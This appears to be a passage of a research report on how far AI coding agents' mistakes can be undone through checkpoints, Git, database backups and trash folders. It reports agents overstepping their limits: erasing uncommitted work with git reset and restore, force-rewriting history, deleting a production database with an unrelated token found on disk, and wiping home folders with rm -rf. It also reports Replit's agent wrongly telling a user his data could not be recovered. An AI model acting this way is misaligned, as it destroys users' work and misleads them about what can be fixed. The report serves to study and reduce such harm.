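Of the 27 checkpoint-and-resume reports, 13 describe failures and 13 describe partial recoveries. Typically, a session resumed only after the user deleted leftover lock files by hand, or it came back without its settings. Human approval failed 9 times. In one case, a Gemini CLI user chose to always allow a stuck package installation, and the agent then ran `rm -rf`, which deletes folders and their contents, on the user's home folders. There are no reports about compensation because none of the harnesses offers it.

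A user of the coding agent Kilo Code found that its revert feature undid the main agent's edits but left those of its subagents, much as the Cursor user did in *Incomplete rollback to the checkpoint when working with subagents*. Kilo also documents that users can revert only to the point before one of their own messages, and that snapshots leave out files that Git ignores. In another report, the undo command of the coding agent Aider discarded the user's own uncommitted work along with a bad edit. Hapuarachchi says these mechanisms did exactly what they were built to do. But Cursor's team called its product's failure to revert subagents' edits a known issue, so the partial recoveries and failures probably include both bugs and deliberate limits. The study graded outcomes but did not record what users had expected.

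Two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, first graded all 50 systems without seeing each other's work, and gave the same grade in 298 of 400 cases. Outcomes seem to have been harder to judge than use, since in 35 cases the models agreed that a report described real use but disagreed about the outcome. Other model-run steps settled the disagreements, and Hapuarachchi then checked every final label against its source. No second person coded the reports independently.

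These counts don't show that rollback fails 14 times out of 15. For 98 of the 128 labels, the only evidence from users is GitHub issues, which people file mostly when something breaks. If 9,990 of 10,000 rewinds in one product worked, the public record might consist of a few complaints about the other ten. The study also recorded one outcome per mechanism for each system, so a rollback feature with a million users counts the same as one with a hundred.

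Comparisons between mechanisms are safer because the bias toward complaints affects all of them, though perhaps not equally. For example, none of the 25 trace-log reports describes an outright failure, but people are likely to mention a log when it helped them find the problem and a rewind when it did not work.

Calculating a failure rate would require knowing how many restores people attempted and how many left something to repair by hand. Vendors are best placed to collect those numbers, but Hapuarachchi found that harness projects seldom publish measurements of their recovery features.

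## Whether Git makes an agent's mistakes recoverable

Many programmers do not rely on their harness's checkpoints because they keep their code in Git. Anthropic and Cursor both recommend Git for changes that their own rewind features miss. The strongest form of this belief, that an agent cannot destroy code kept in Git, is nearly true for committed work. But a file can be in a Git project for months without Git having a copy of its current contents.

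### What Git stores, and when

When a programmer at the web shop changes a rate in `shipping.json` and saves the file, Git does not yet store the change. The project's ordinary files on disk, which Git calls the working tree, keep no history, and each save overwrites the last.

`git add shipping.json` copies the file into the staging area, which holds what will go into the next commit. The staging area has one version of each file, so adding the file again replaces the earlier version. `git commit` then makes a commit, which *Analyzing and Evaluating the Behavior of Git Diff and Merge* (2025) defines as a snapshot of the entire repository. Each commit refers to the one before it, and this chain is the project's history. Git stores the history in a hidden `.git` folder inside the project folder. *The Essence of Git* (2026) explains that commits are immutable.

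Commands that seem to delete a commit usually move the branch, which is a named pointer to the newest commit in a line of work. The old commit stays in `.git`, and a local log called the reflog records where the branch pointed before. By default, Git keeps reflog entries for 90 days, or 30 days if the commit is no longer in the branch's history. After that, Git's periodic cleanup (garbage collection) can delete the commit.

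Finally, `git push` copies commits to a remote repository, often on GitHub. The remote does not receive uncommitted work, ignored files or the reflog.

### What survives each command

At 9:00 the programmer makes a commit but does not push it. By noon they have three hours of uncommitted work, which consists of edits to `shipping.json` and a new file, `rates.js`, that they have never added to Git. The folder also contains `shop.db`, a test database that they have told Git to ignore. An agent then runs one of these commands, in which `HEAD~1` means the commit before the current one:

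| Command | 9:00 commit | Edits to `shipping.json` | New `rates.js` | Ignored `shop.db` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `git reset --hard` | Kept | Lost | Kept | Kept |
| `git reset --hard HEAD~1` | Off the branch, but in the reflog for about 30 days | Lost | Kept | Kept |
| `git restore .` or `git checkout -- .` | Kept | Lost | Kept | Kept |
| `git clean -fd` | Kept | Kept | Lost | Kept |
| `git clean -fdx` | Kept | Kept | Lost | Lost |
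| `git push --force` | Kept, and copied to the remote | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| `rm -rf .git` | Lost, because nobody pushed it | Kept | Kept | Kept |

"Lost" here means Git has no copy, though a backup or the editor's file history might. GitHub's *How to undo (almost) anything with Git* (2015) says of edits discarded with `git checkout`: "They were never committed, so Git can't help us recover them later."

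Staging gives some protection. If the programmer had run `git add shipping.json` at 11:00, `git restore .` would return the file to its 11:00 version and lose only the last hour's edits. A hard reset would also remove the 11:00 version from the staging area, but its contents would remain in `.git` as an unlabeled leftover, which `git fsck --lost-found` can find. Git's automatic cleanup normally keeps such leftovers for at least two weeks.

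*Git: avoid reset --hard, use reset --keep instead* (Adam, 2024) shows that `git reset --keep` moves the branch to another commit and retains uncommitted changes. An agent could use it in many places where it now uses `--hard`.

A forced push does not harm the programmer's own files, but it replaces the remote branch with the local one. If a colleague has pushed a commit that the programmer's copy lacks, that commit disappears from the remote branch. The colleague probably still has it on their machine. Otherwise, recovery depends on how long the hosting service keeps commits that are no longer on a branch.

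Deleting `.git` leaves the working files in place but removes the local history, including the reflog that would help recover it. Anything already pushed can be recovered from the remote. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, point out that `.git` is an ordinary folder that an agent can delete or overwrite. They built a filesystem that holds back all of an agent's file changes until the user accepts them. A product's own undo can also remove the history. In *Undo changes deleted entire repo*, a Cursor user describes clicking undo on one file and losing the whole project folder.

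Ignored files, such as those holding passwords or local databases, are often the hardest to recreate. This was true of the files the Cursor user lost when a test emptied an ignored folder. New files are easier to protect, but someone has to remember to add them to Git.

### Agents that run destructive Git commands

A Cursor user showed an agent the list of changed files in a project and told it not to commit some of them. The agent ran `git restore` on a bibliography file, which erased several new entries. According to *Cursor agent just delete my changes by "git restore" in sandbox*, neither Git nor Cursor's history had a copy. The sandbox did not help because the file was one that the agent was allowed to change. Cursor's team called this a known issue and advised users to commit or stash their work before giving an agent any Git-related task. (A stash is a set of uncommitted changes that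 Git saves and puts aside.)

Other users had also asked for something harmless:

- In *Composer 2 deleted pending changes*, a user wanted a pull request, a proposed change for others to review, that contained only styling. The agent committed the styling without preserving the rest of the uncommitted work. Cursor's team suggested looking in the reflog, the stash list, Git's leftovers and the editor's local history.
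- In *Agent parallel subagents overwrite dirty worktree*, a user asked for a large restructuring of the code. Several subagents overwrote each other's edits, and the attempt to clean up reportedly used `git reset --hard` and `git clean`. This erased earlier uncommitted work and project policy files that nobody had ever committed.
- In *How I recovered code that Claude lost*, a user asked Claude Code to remove a file from the project's entire history. Claude made a backup branch, then used `--force` to override a safety check and rewrote every branch in the repository. The rewriting command also ran garbage collection, so the usual 30 days did not apply, and the user had never pushed the code.

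The last case counts most against the belief because it involved committed work. The backup branch was in the repository whose history Claude was rewriting, so it offered little protection against this command. A copy on a remote would have protected the work.

Users can also think work is gone when it is not. *Cursor IDE silently runs git stash + git reset HEAD* describes a session of about two and a half hours in which changes to more than 25 files vanished from the project folder. The user reported them as lost, but Cursor's team replied in the same thread that `git stash pop` should restore them, since `git stash` had saved them.

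The user complained that the agent had discarded changes to the bibliography file without asking. They did not say they had expected Git to have a copy.

In several of these cases, the agent had to guess what to do with work that the request did not mention. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of guessing with 69 tasks, including resetting a branch, cleaning up generated files and dropping an old stash. Each request had 32 versions, from fully explicit to vague. A vague version might ask the agent to delete "the old one" when several objects fit. In 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which agents acted, depending on the agent and model, they changed the wrong thing or did more than the task required. These figures do not estimate how often agents destroy uncommitted work in normal use, because most of the tasks did not involve Git, most of the requests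 were vague by design, and the agents ran without approval prompts.

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) reports more reassuring results. It recreated ten incidents in which agents had taken destructive actions, running OpenAI's Codex CLI and Claude Code unattended with approval prompts off. Neither product caused harm in any of its 27 sessions on nine of the incidents, but both repeated the tenth, a file deletion, every time. With only three sessions per incident for each product, the test could easily miss an occasional failure.

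### How well committed work survives

A faulty command run by the agent in Antigravity, Google's agent-based code editor, emptied about 54 of a user's source files. The agent's Python code opened each file for writing, which erased it, before trying to read it. According to *Antigravity's Python rewrite command emptied dozens of source files*, the product's undo had no visible effect. Git restored the committed code, so the user lost only the work since the last commit.

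Zhong and colleagues studied 290 public reports of agents misusing files. Among the cases where they could tell whether the user had recovered, 31% were easy to fix, for example with `git checkout`, and 29% took substantial effort. In another 17%, the user lost some of the affected data, such as uncommitted work, and in 23% they lost all of it. Public reports over-represent failures, so Git's real record is probably better. But 42% of the reports involved harm outside the project folder, which the project's Git history can't reverse.

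Users are therefore largely right that Git makes an agent's mistakes in code recoverable, if they commit often and push to a remote that the agent cannot overwrite. The most they can normally lose is the work since the last commit, or since the last push if the agent destroys `.git`. Going three hours without a commit while an agent works in the same folder puts a lot of work at risk.

### Undoing an agent's commit

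If an agent commits something by mistake, the usual remedy is a soft reset, `git reset --soft HEAD~1`, which moves the branch back one commit and leaves the staging area and working files unchanged. Waghmare and Sufi tested whether this returns everything to how it was before the commit by comparing the branch, the staging area, the files and the markers Git keeps during an unfinished merge. They ran each scenario on two test files, then repeated the whole experiment and got identical results.

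After an ordinary commit, the soft reset restored all of these. If the agent's commit had completed a pending merge, the reset restored the branch, staging area and files but not the merge markers. A merge combines two lines of work, and the markers record which line Git is bringing in. Without them, Git treats the next commit as an ordinary edit. The code is correct, but the history does not show that the two lines were joined, so a later merge could raise the same conflicts.

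The soft reset also went wrong when a contributor had committed after the agent. `HEAD~1` always refers to the commit before the newest one, so the reset took the contributor's commit off the branch and left the agent's in place. The contributor's file was still on disk. Checking first that the agent's commit was the newest prevented this but left the mistake for a person to fix, much like the guarded restore in Waghmare and Sufi's file experiment.

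No code was lost in these tests, and Waghmare and Sufi do not rule out that another procedure would restore the merge markers. But they had provisionally classed an agent's commit as fully restorable, and the merge result means this is true only under certain conditions.

The coding agent Aider bases its undo command on Git. Aider's *Git integration* explains that the agent commits each of its edits. If a file already has uncommitted changes, Aider first commits those separately, so that `/undo` can remove the agent's work and leave the user's. Even so, the Aider user in Hapuarachchi's study lost uncommitted work to `/undo`. The separate commit protects only changes made before Aider edits a file. An undo that resets the files on disk could erase uncommitted changes the user makes after that edit.

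### What developers get wrong about Git

*WatChat* (Chandra, Collins and colleagues, 2024) lists 25 misconceptions that a user might have about Git, compiled by going through a standard Git textbook. One is that switching branches saves uncommitted changes on the old branch, when Git carries them over to the new one. A user with this misconception believes that Git has saved a copy of work that exists only in the project folder. The list shows which mistakes are plausible but not how common they are.

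There is less evidence from actual users. *An Empirical Investigation of Command-Line Customization* (2020) found that some people define shortcuts that add every new file before each commit, which suggests that they have trouble with staging. Without such a shortcut, a programmer could easily think that `rates.js` was in the last commit when it was not. In a poll reported in *Some Git poll results* (Evans, 2024), 14% of respondents had "literally no idea" what `HEAD` means. They would struggle to judge whether to approve `git reset --hard HEAD~1`. Evans cautions that the polls were unscientific and that her followers are not typical Git users.

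Other research suggests that users may instead underestimate what Git can recover, at least for committed work. Chandra and colleagues cite *Do Developers Really Know How to Use Git Commands?* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) and *A Case of Computational Thinking* (Church, Söderberg and Elango) for the finding that users typically dread Git because they fear losing work permanently. But these studies concern people who type the commands themselves. Someone could be nervous about running `git reset` and still assume that a project in Git is safe with an agent. To find out, researchers would need to show developers something like the noon example and ask what they expected to survive.

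### Code that has already run

Git restores the text of a program but does not reverse what the program did. Suppose the agent writes a script called `fix_prices.py`, commits it and runs it, and the script puts wrong prices in 200 rows of the live database and emails 40 customers. Running `git revert` makes a new commit that removes the script, but the wrong prices are still in the database and the customers still have the emails. If the script included a function for putting the old prices back, the revert removes that too, and the programmer has to retrieve it from the earlier commit to use it.

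Pushing a commit can have effects that Git can't undo. Many teams set up their servers to deploy whatever reaches the main branch, so customers may use a faulty version before anyone reverts it. If the agent commits a file of passwords and pushes it to a public repository, rewriting the history removes the file from the branch but not from copies other people have already downloaded, so the programmer has to change the passwords.

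## Databases, backups and restore windows

Reverting `fix_prices.py` leaves the 200 wrong prices in place because they are in a database, which is usually a separate program with its own files, often on another company's server. SQLite is a partial exception because it keeps a whole database in one ordinary file, which a checkpoint of the entire project might include.

Reverting only the code can also break a working online shop. Suppose the agent renamed the database column `price` to `unit_price` and updated the shop's code to match. After a revert, the code queries `price` again, but that column no longer exists, so the product pages fail.

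### Transactions

A transaction is a group of database changes that take effect together or not at all. An agent opens one with `BEGIN`, makes its changes, and ends it with `COMMIT`, which makes them permanent, or `ROLLBACK`, which discards them. Suppose the agent means to change 20 prices and the database reports that it has changed 200. If the agent has not committed, `ROLLBACK` returns every row to its old value. Under the usual settings, nobody else could see the new prices in the meantime, so the rollback restores the earlier state almost exactly.

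Once a transaction is committed, `ROLLBACK` can no longer undo its changes. Most database tools commit each statement automatically unless the user opens a transaction first, so an agent that sends a single `UPDATE` command normally can't roll it back. Within a transaction, PostgreSQL can roll back `DROP TABLE`, which deletes a table, but MySQL commits that command immediately.

A harness could keep the transaction open until the user has reviewed the changes, but the database locks the changed rows until the transaction ends. If each sale also updates a stock count in those rows, customers could not check out while the user was reading. So the agent has almost always committed its changes by the time a user presses rewind.

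### Backups and point-in-time restore

Undoing a committed change usually requires a copy of the data from before the change. A snapshot records a database's storage at one moment, and many hosting companies offer scheduled snapshots as backups. If the last backup ran at midnight and the agent made its mistake at 14:00, restoring the backup also erases 14 hours of other people's work.

Older backups are usually further apart. *Backups*, from the app and database host Railway, lists daily backups kept for 6 days, weekly ones for 27 days and monthly ones for 89 days. On this schedule, a user who discovers a mistake after ten days has to go back to a weekly copy.

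Point-in-time restore avoids these gaps. PostgreSQL records every change in a log, and the host keeps this log along with an occasional full copy of the database. To return the database to 13:59, the host restores the last full copy made before then and replays the logged changes up to that time. Railway recommends this method for mistakes that happen between two snapshots.

The log takes up storage, so hosts keep only the most recent part of it. With a seven-day window, a user can reverse a mistake made at 14:00 on Monday until 14:00 the following Monday. After that, every moment they can restore to already contains the mistake.

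### Replit's two databases

Replit hosts apps that its AI agent builds. An app can have a development database for testing and a production database that holds the live data. Replit's checkpoints include the project files, the agent's conversation and the development database. Replit says, "Checkpoint rollback never touches your production database."

Replit gives two different accounts of whether a rollback restores the development database. According to its database documentation, a rollback restores that database together with the files, but *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* states that rollbacks leave it unchanged unless users select "Database". That page opens with the promise that "you never have to worry about losing your work" and mentions the limit on production data only in a note further down.

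Users therefore have three recovery methods, with different windows:

| Method | What it restores | How far back | What happens to the current data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint rollback | Files, conversation and (by default or by choice) the development database | Any checkpoint the agent made | Production data stays as it is |
| Point-in-time restore | Production database, to any second in the window | 7 days by default; Pro, Teams and Enterprise plans can choose 28 | The old data replaces it, and users cannot restore forward again |
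| Daily backup, if turned on | Production database, as of one moment each day | 7 days on Core; 7, 14 or 28 on Pro, Teams and Enterprise | Replit keeps it, but only its support team can bring it back |

Users on any plan can also shorten the point-in-time window to as little as six hours or turn it off. Lengthening it later does not restore expired history. To return a live app fully to an earlier moment, a user has to restore the production database, roll the code back to the matching checkpoint and publish the app again.

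A restore can fail even within its window. In *Lost of database records-horror story in progress*, a Replit user described losing every record in their only database on a Sunday. They were calm at first, writing "OK no issue i have 7 days revert history", but the restore failed with an error. On Friday, which they believed was the last working day before the history expired, they were still waiting for Replit's support team. The thread ends without an outcome, and the user did not say what had deleted the records.

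The post is unusually direct evidence of what a user believed, because it describes what they had expected before the restore failed. They knew correctly that Replit offered a seven-day history, but they assumed that a restore within that window would work. Users can also underestimate what a restore can recover. In July 2025, Replit's agent wrongly told the investor Jason Lemkin that a rollback could not recover his data.

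### Orders that a restore discards

Even a successful restore can do damage, because it returns the whole database to an earlier moment and not just the rows the agent changed. Suppose the web shop has 240 open orders at 13:59, all paid for but not yet shipped. At 14:00 the agent commits the wrong prices. Over the next three hours, customers place 60 new orders and cancel 8 of the earlier ones, and the warehouse ships 30 of the earlier ones. At 17:00 the owner notices the prices and restores the database to 13:59:

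| Orders | Actual state at 17:00 | State in the restored database |
|---|---|---|
| 202 earlier orders with no changes | Open | Open |
| 30 earlier orders, since shipped | Shipped | Open, so the warehouse may ship them again |
| 8 earlier orders, since cancelled | Cancelled | Open, so the warehouse may ship them |
| 60 new orders | Open | Missing, although the customers have paid |
| **Total open** | **262** | **240** |

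The restore corrects 200 prices but makes 98 orders wrong. The owner may not notice at first, because the number of open orders is off by only 22. Waghmare and Sufi found the same failure when they restored whole files, but here the lost changes belong to dozens of customers.

When a mistake affects only certain rows, it is usually better to look up the old values and write back only those. Replit lets users browse the production database as it was at a past moment without changing the live data, so the owner could find the 200 old prices there and restore them without changing the 98 orders. The owner would need to skip any price that someone had deliberately changed since 14:00, and would still have to settle up with anyone who bought at a wrong price.

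If the agent has deleted everything, a full restore makes sense, but the owner should first save anything that customers have added since. This is especially important with a service like Replit's point-in-time restore, which cannot return to a later point after going back. When Railway restores a volume backup, it keeps the replaced disk, so the owner could still copy the 60 orders from it. However, restoring a Railway backup also removes any newer ones.

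### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, a Cursor agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted PocketOS's production database. The founder, Jer Crane, described the deletion in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, which he posted on X the next day.

According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in staging, a separate environment for testing, when it found that some credentials did not match. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, a virtual disk at PocketOS's host, Railway. This required an API token, a password for programs, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also gave permission to delete volumes. The agent sent Railway's API the command `volumeDelete` for a volume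 that held the live database, and Railway deleted the volume without asking for confirmation. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging.

Crane wrote that Railway kept the volume's backups in the volume itself, so the same command deleted them too. The latest backup he could recover was three months old. He restored it and spent Saturday helping rental companies reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. PocketOS's newest customers were missing from the restored database, but the payment service Stripe still had their records and was still billing them.

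Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Crane announced on Sunday that the data had been recovered. Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both said the recovery took 30 minutes once they were in contact. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab confirms in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the customer has all its data again. Crane's first post is therefore reliable about that weekend but not about the final outcome.

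News reports also confuse the companies involved. Leib incorrectly describes Cursor as Railway's product, and Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, incorrectly says that Anthropic operates it.

Crane and Railway disagree about some of the causes. Crane writes that every Railway token has full access. Abdelwahab replies that Railway also offered tokens limited to one workspace or project, but concedes that this choice was not obvious when creating a token. He says the deletion made PocketOS's own backups "look unavailable" in the dashboard. Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site for every customer, including those who have not set up backups themselves. Abdelwahab does not say which copy the restored data came from.

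Railway already had an undo feature for this kind of deletion. When a person deleted a volume in the dashboard, Railway waited 48 hours before erasing it, and the person could cancel in that time. The company had advertised such a grace period in *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*. But the API command the agent used erased the volume immediately. A user who had learned from the dashboard that deletions were reversible would have wrongly expected to be able to undo the same deletion by an agent. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the API, and it now delays the deletion of backups too.

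Crane told ABC News, "I thought we were protected." He also wrote that he would never have stored the token had he known what it could delete, so he clearly misjudged the agent's access. It is less clear what he believed about the backups. Railway's documentation warns that wiping a volume deletes its backups. Crane called this warning "buried," which suggests that he had not seen it, but he did not say so. He gave no sign of having relied on Cursor's checkpoints.

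### Copies an agent cannot delete

A backup protects against an agent only if the agent cannot delete it with any credential it has been given or can find. The PocketOS agent used a token that nobody had given it for its task. Keeping more backups in the same volume does not help against `volumeDelete`, which deletes them all. To check their own setup, users would have to list every key the agent can read and check whether any can delete or disable the backups. Railway's offsite copies apparently survived because customers' tokens gave no control over them.

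A delay before deletion can also help, even when the agent can request the deletion, but only if the agent cannot skip the delay and somebody notices in time. If an agent requests deletion of a volume at 18:00 on a Friday and the delay is 48 hours, the volume is permanently deleted at 18:00 on Sunday, before anyone is back at work.

Offsite copies also have limits. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a Railway customer had lost data to a command that deletes a group of tables and anything that depends on them. The customer cited the PocketOS recovery and asked Railway to check for the same kind of snapshot. The customer was told these were "two very different scenarios", because Railway's safeguard covers the deletion of a volume and this command had deleted only the tables inside one.

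The customer probably saw both events as the loss of a database. Their request shows they hoped the PocketOS rescue would apply to them, but it doesn't show that they had counted on it before the accident. News of a successful recovery could still lead other users to overestimate what a host can restore.

### The missing television season

On 14 October 2026, the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished edit of a reality series, *The Challenge Sverige*. The newspaper's unnamed sources said the production company, Mastiff, had given the agent access to the server. Örn (2026), in *TV4 skjuter upp premiär*, reported the same day that the broadcaster, TV4, confirmed a "technical breakdown" but did not know of any AI involvement.

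TV4 then investigated and denied the claim. It found that human error caused the deletion and that no AI was involved (Priestley, 2026, *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*). Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* also gives TV4's explanation, but readers who saw only the headline would have missed it. The claim came from unnamed sources, and a named executive cited an investigation in denying it, so the case should not count as an agent incident unless better evidence appears.

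The failed backup is better established because TV4's programme director, Mia Lindqvist, acknowledged it. The raw footage survived, so editors can cut the season again, but the premiere has moved from 22 November to 2027. None of these reports explains how the backup failed. It may never have run, or it may have been stored on the server that lost the edit. Either way, the edit would have been just as hard to recover if an agent had deleted it.

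A backup can also be intact but unusable. In *Postgres backup restore creates volume that never attaches, then is garbage-collected*, Railway's staff assured a customer that two backups of about 1.1 GB were safe. But each attempt to restore one created a new volume that never connected to the database, and Railway's system then deleted the volume. The dashboard can list such a backup for months without showing the fault. A trial restore would have exposed it before the customer needed the data.

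## Deletions that bypass the trash

Unlike a backup, a trash folder doesn't have to be set up beforehand. Moving a file to the trash in Google Drive is a soft delete, which hides an item but keeps it recoverable for a set period. Drive keeps the file and sets its `trashed` field to true, according to Google's developer guide. Restoring the file sets the field back to false. If nobody restores it, Drive erases it after 30 days.

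People who have used trash folders have good reason to think of deleting as reversible. Apple's *Delete files and folders on Mac* explains that an item dragged to the Bin isn't deleted until the user empties it, and macOS normally shows a warning before emptying. An agent can use the same menus, but it often sends a request to a service's API or runs a shell command instead, and some of these routes skip the trash. A user who asks an agent to delete files may wrongly expect to find them in the trash afterwards. This is an inference from how the products work, not a measurement of what users expect.

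Users can also be wrong about how long the trash keeps files. Before 13 October 2020, Drive kept trashed files until the user emptied the trash. Since then, it has deleted them after 30 days (Google, 2020). On a Mac, the Bin keeps local files until the user empties it, unless they turn on a 30-day timer. Files from iCloud Drive disappear from the Bin after 30 days regardless of that setting.

### What clicks and commands do in each service

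| Service | Deleting by click | Deleting by API call or shell command | Who can recover an item that skipped the trash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail | Trash for 30 days | `messages.delete` erases the message immediately; `messages.trash` uses the trash | Not the user; possibly a company administrator |
| Google Drive | Trash for 30 days | `files.delete` skips the trash; `files.update` can use it | Not the user; possibly a company administrator |
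| OneDrive | Recycle bin for 30 days, or 93 by default on work and school accounts | `DELETE` uses the recycle bin; `permanentDelete` skips it | Nobody, according to Microsoft |
| Outlook mail on Exchange Online | Deleted Items, then a hidden folder for 14 days by default | `permanentDelete` moves the message to a folder that mail programs cannot open | An administrator, depending on the settings |
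| Windows | Recycle Bin, with an optional timer | `del` skips the Recycle Bin | Possibly the user, with recovery software |
| macOS | Bin, with an optional timer | `rm` skips the Bin; `trash` uses it | The user, from a backup |

Google's and Microsoft's file APIs use "delete" differently. Drive's `delete` method removes a file permanently, and a developer who wants to move it to the trash has to update its `trashed` field instead. Microsoft's `DELETE` request sends a OneDrive file to the recycle bin, and permanent deletion requires a separate call. A model that has learned one company's convention could easily misapply it to the other's API. For Gmail, Google's reference page for `messages.delete` recommends using `messages.trash` instead.

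Permissions do not always distinguish between moving an item to the trash and deleting it permanently. Microsoft's calls for the two kinds of file deletion require the same minimum permission, so an agent allowed to move files to the recycle bin can also bypass it. Personal accounts may be an exception. In *OneDrive Permanently Delete Item*, a thread started by Pernot (2024), a Microsoft employee replied that these accounts do not support the permanent deletion call. In Gmail, by contrast, permanent deletion through `messages.delete` requires one broad permission, which a user can withhold while still letting an agent move messages to the trash.

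Railway had the same kind of split before the PocketOS deletion, with a 48-hour delay in its dashboard and none in its API.

### One request carried out twice

Suppose the owner of the web shop wants to clear out a Drive folder of 300 old invoices. The owner created all the invoices and has shared the folder with an accountant.

On 1 March, the owner right-clicks the folder and moves it to the trash. On 12 March, the accountant asks for one of the invoices, so the owner restores the folder from the trash. If the accountant had asked on 10 April, the owner would have been too late, because Drive would have erased the folder on 31 March. On a personal account, the folder would then normally be unrecoverable. If the shop used Google Workspace, Google's service for organizations, an administrator could restore it for another 25 days, until 25 April. According to Google's *Recover deleted files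 and folders for Drive users*, the administrator cannot restore a single folder, only everything the owner deleted within a chosen range of dates. The owner would then have to share the folder with the accountant again.

Now suppose the owner asks an agent to delete the folder, and the agent calls `files.delete` with the folder's ID. This erases the folder and all 300 invoices, for the accountant as well as the owner. Drive returns an empty response. When the accountant asks for the invoice on 12 March, the owner finds nothing in the trash. A Workspace administrator might be able to restore the invoices until 26 March. However, Google says the 25-day recovery period starts when a user empties the trash, and does not specify whether it also covers files that a program deleted. By 10 April that period would be over, and the shop would need a copy from elsewhere, such as one kept under a company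 retention rule.

The agent could have called `files.update` and set `trashed` to true, with the same result as the owner's click. Recovery depends on the method the agent chose, as with the price list deleted in Claude Code, and the agent's closing message might be the same either way.

### Recovering items after a "permanent" deletion

Exchange Online, Microsoft's mail service for organizations, deletes a message in stages. According to Microsoft's *Recoverable Items folder in Exchange Online*, an ordinary deletion moves the message to Deleted Items. If the user deletes it again, or presses Shift+Delete in the first place, it moves to a hidden folder called Recoverable Items. Microsoft uses the term "soft delete" only for this second stage. The user can retrieve the message from Recoverable Items for 14 days by default, or up to 30 if an administrator extends the period.

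The permanent-delete call skips both stages that a user can reverse. *How to Permanently Remove Mailbox Items with the Graph API* (Office 365 IT Pros, 2025) describes a test that used the call to delete an old subscription notice. The API gave no confirmation prompt or success message. The notice moved to a subfolder called Purges, which Outlook cannot open, and viewing it there required a specialist tool.

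How long a message stays in the Purges folder depends on the organization's settings. According to Office 365 IT Pros, Exchange should remove it at the next routine cleanup unless the mailbox is under a hold, such as one for a lawsuit. But Microsoft says that if the single item recovery setting is on, the message stays until the retention period ends, and an administrator can find it with a legal search tool. Users cannot purge items when this setting is on, so an agent with only the user's access presumably cannot either.

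Google's *Restore a user's permanently deleted email* gives Workspace administrators 25 days to restore a Gmail message after it leaves the trash, but does not address messages that an API call erased. It is still worth asking an administrator promptly, since the process can take several days.

Users can sometimes recover a local file deleted with the `del` command, although Microsoft's *del* says they can't. Microsoft offers Windows File Recovery, a program for files that are no longer in the Recycle Bin. It can work because Windows marks the deleted file's space as free but does not immediately overwrite the contents. Any further use of the computer reduces the chance of recovery. An agent that keeps installing packages or writing files after a mistaken deletion may overwrite the deleted data, so the user should stop it before trying anything else. Even then, recovery may fail. Undelete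 tools did not help the Cursor user whose data folder a test had emptied.

### Why an agent may choose permanent deletion

An agent can use only the tools a developer has given it, and the developer may have connected "delete" to the method that deletes permanently. Glama, a directory of agent tools, lists one named `delete_message` whose code calls Gmail's `messages.delete`. The tool's description mentions that the deletion is permanent, but a user who sees only the name in an approval prompt might expect it to work like Gmail's delete button. The automation product BlinkOps has a "Delete File" action that bypasses Drive's trash, according to BlinkOps' *Delete File*.

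The same problem arises when the agent writes its own code. The page for the JavaScript package `trash` on the npm registry lists three common ways to delete files in JavaScript: `fs.unlink`, `del` and `rimraf`. All three delete files permanently. An agent that writes a cleanup script with any of them bypasses the trash without running `rm` or calling a cloud service.

Sometimes the user's request itself calls for permanent deletion. Drive limits how many items an account can hold, and trashed files still count towards the limit, according to Google's developer guide. If the owner asks an agent to make room in a full Drive, moving files to the trash won't free any. The agent might erase the files directly or call `emptyTrash`, which permanently removes everything the user has moved to the trash. That could include unrelated files, such as a contract the owner trashed by mistake the day before.

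A harness could warn the user if it knew which tools delete permanently, but the standard labels are too coarse for this. Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside services. Developers can label a tool as destructive under this protocol, but Waghmare and Sufi point out that the label does not directly specify how long a deleted item is kept or who is allowed to restore it. They compared the protocol's labels with their own draft ratings for 481 tools, not just those that delete things, and the two disagreed on 118. For 20 tools, the protocol's labels would have let the agent proceed without approval where the draft ratings required it, and for another 41 the reverse was true. Neither set is an established standard of accuracy, so these figures don't show how often the protocol's labels are wrong.

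### Home folders deleted from the shell

A Gemini CLI user in Hapuarachchi's study asked the agent to set up a new project, and it deleted the user's home folders with `rm -rf`. The `f` suppresses the command's confirmation prompts, according to the macOS manual page *RM(1)*. The user had already turned off Gemini CLI's own approval step by clicking "allow always" on a stuck package installation, so the command ran without any confirmation.

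A project's checkpoints and Git history would not cover most of what a home folder usually holds, such as documents, photos and settings. Hapuarachchi writes that the user lost something, but doesn't say how much or whether the user recovered any of it. The case is good evidence that an approval can cover more than the user intended, but it doesn't show that the user overestimated what they could recover.

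gentic.news, summarizing a guide by the developer Owen Fox, lists two similar incidents with Claude Code. On 21 October 2025 it wiped Mike Wolak's home directory with a command containing a tilde (`~`), which the shell replaces with the path to the user's home folder. A stray tilde can therefore turn a command meant for one small folder into one that deletes nearly everything a person has saved. On 26 February 2026, Claude Code ran `rm -rf` on a project folder without authorization. These are secondhand accounts, so they are weaker evidence than a report from the users themselves.

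In *Gemini CLI Bug Report*, a user describes the agent deleting a folder called "Claude-code-experiments" without permission. The user suspected that the agent targeted the folder because it was named after a competitor's product. Neither a single deletion nor the explanation the model gave when the user confronted it can establish that, because a model may be wrong about its own behavior.

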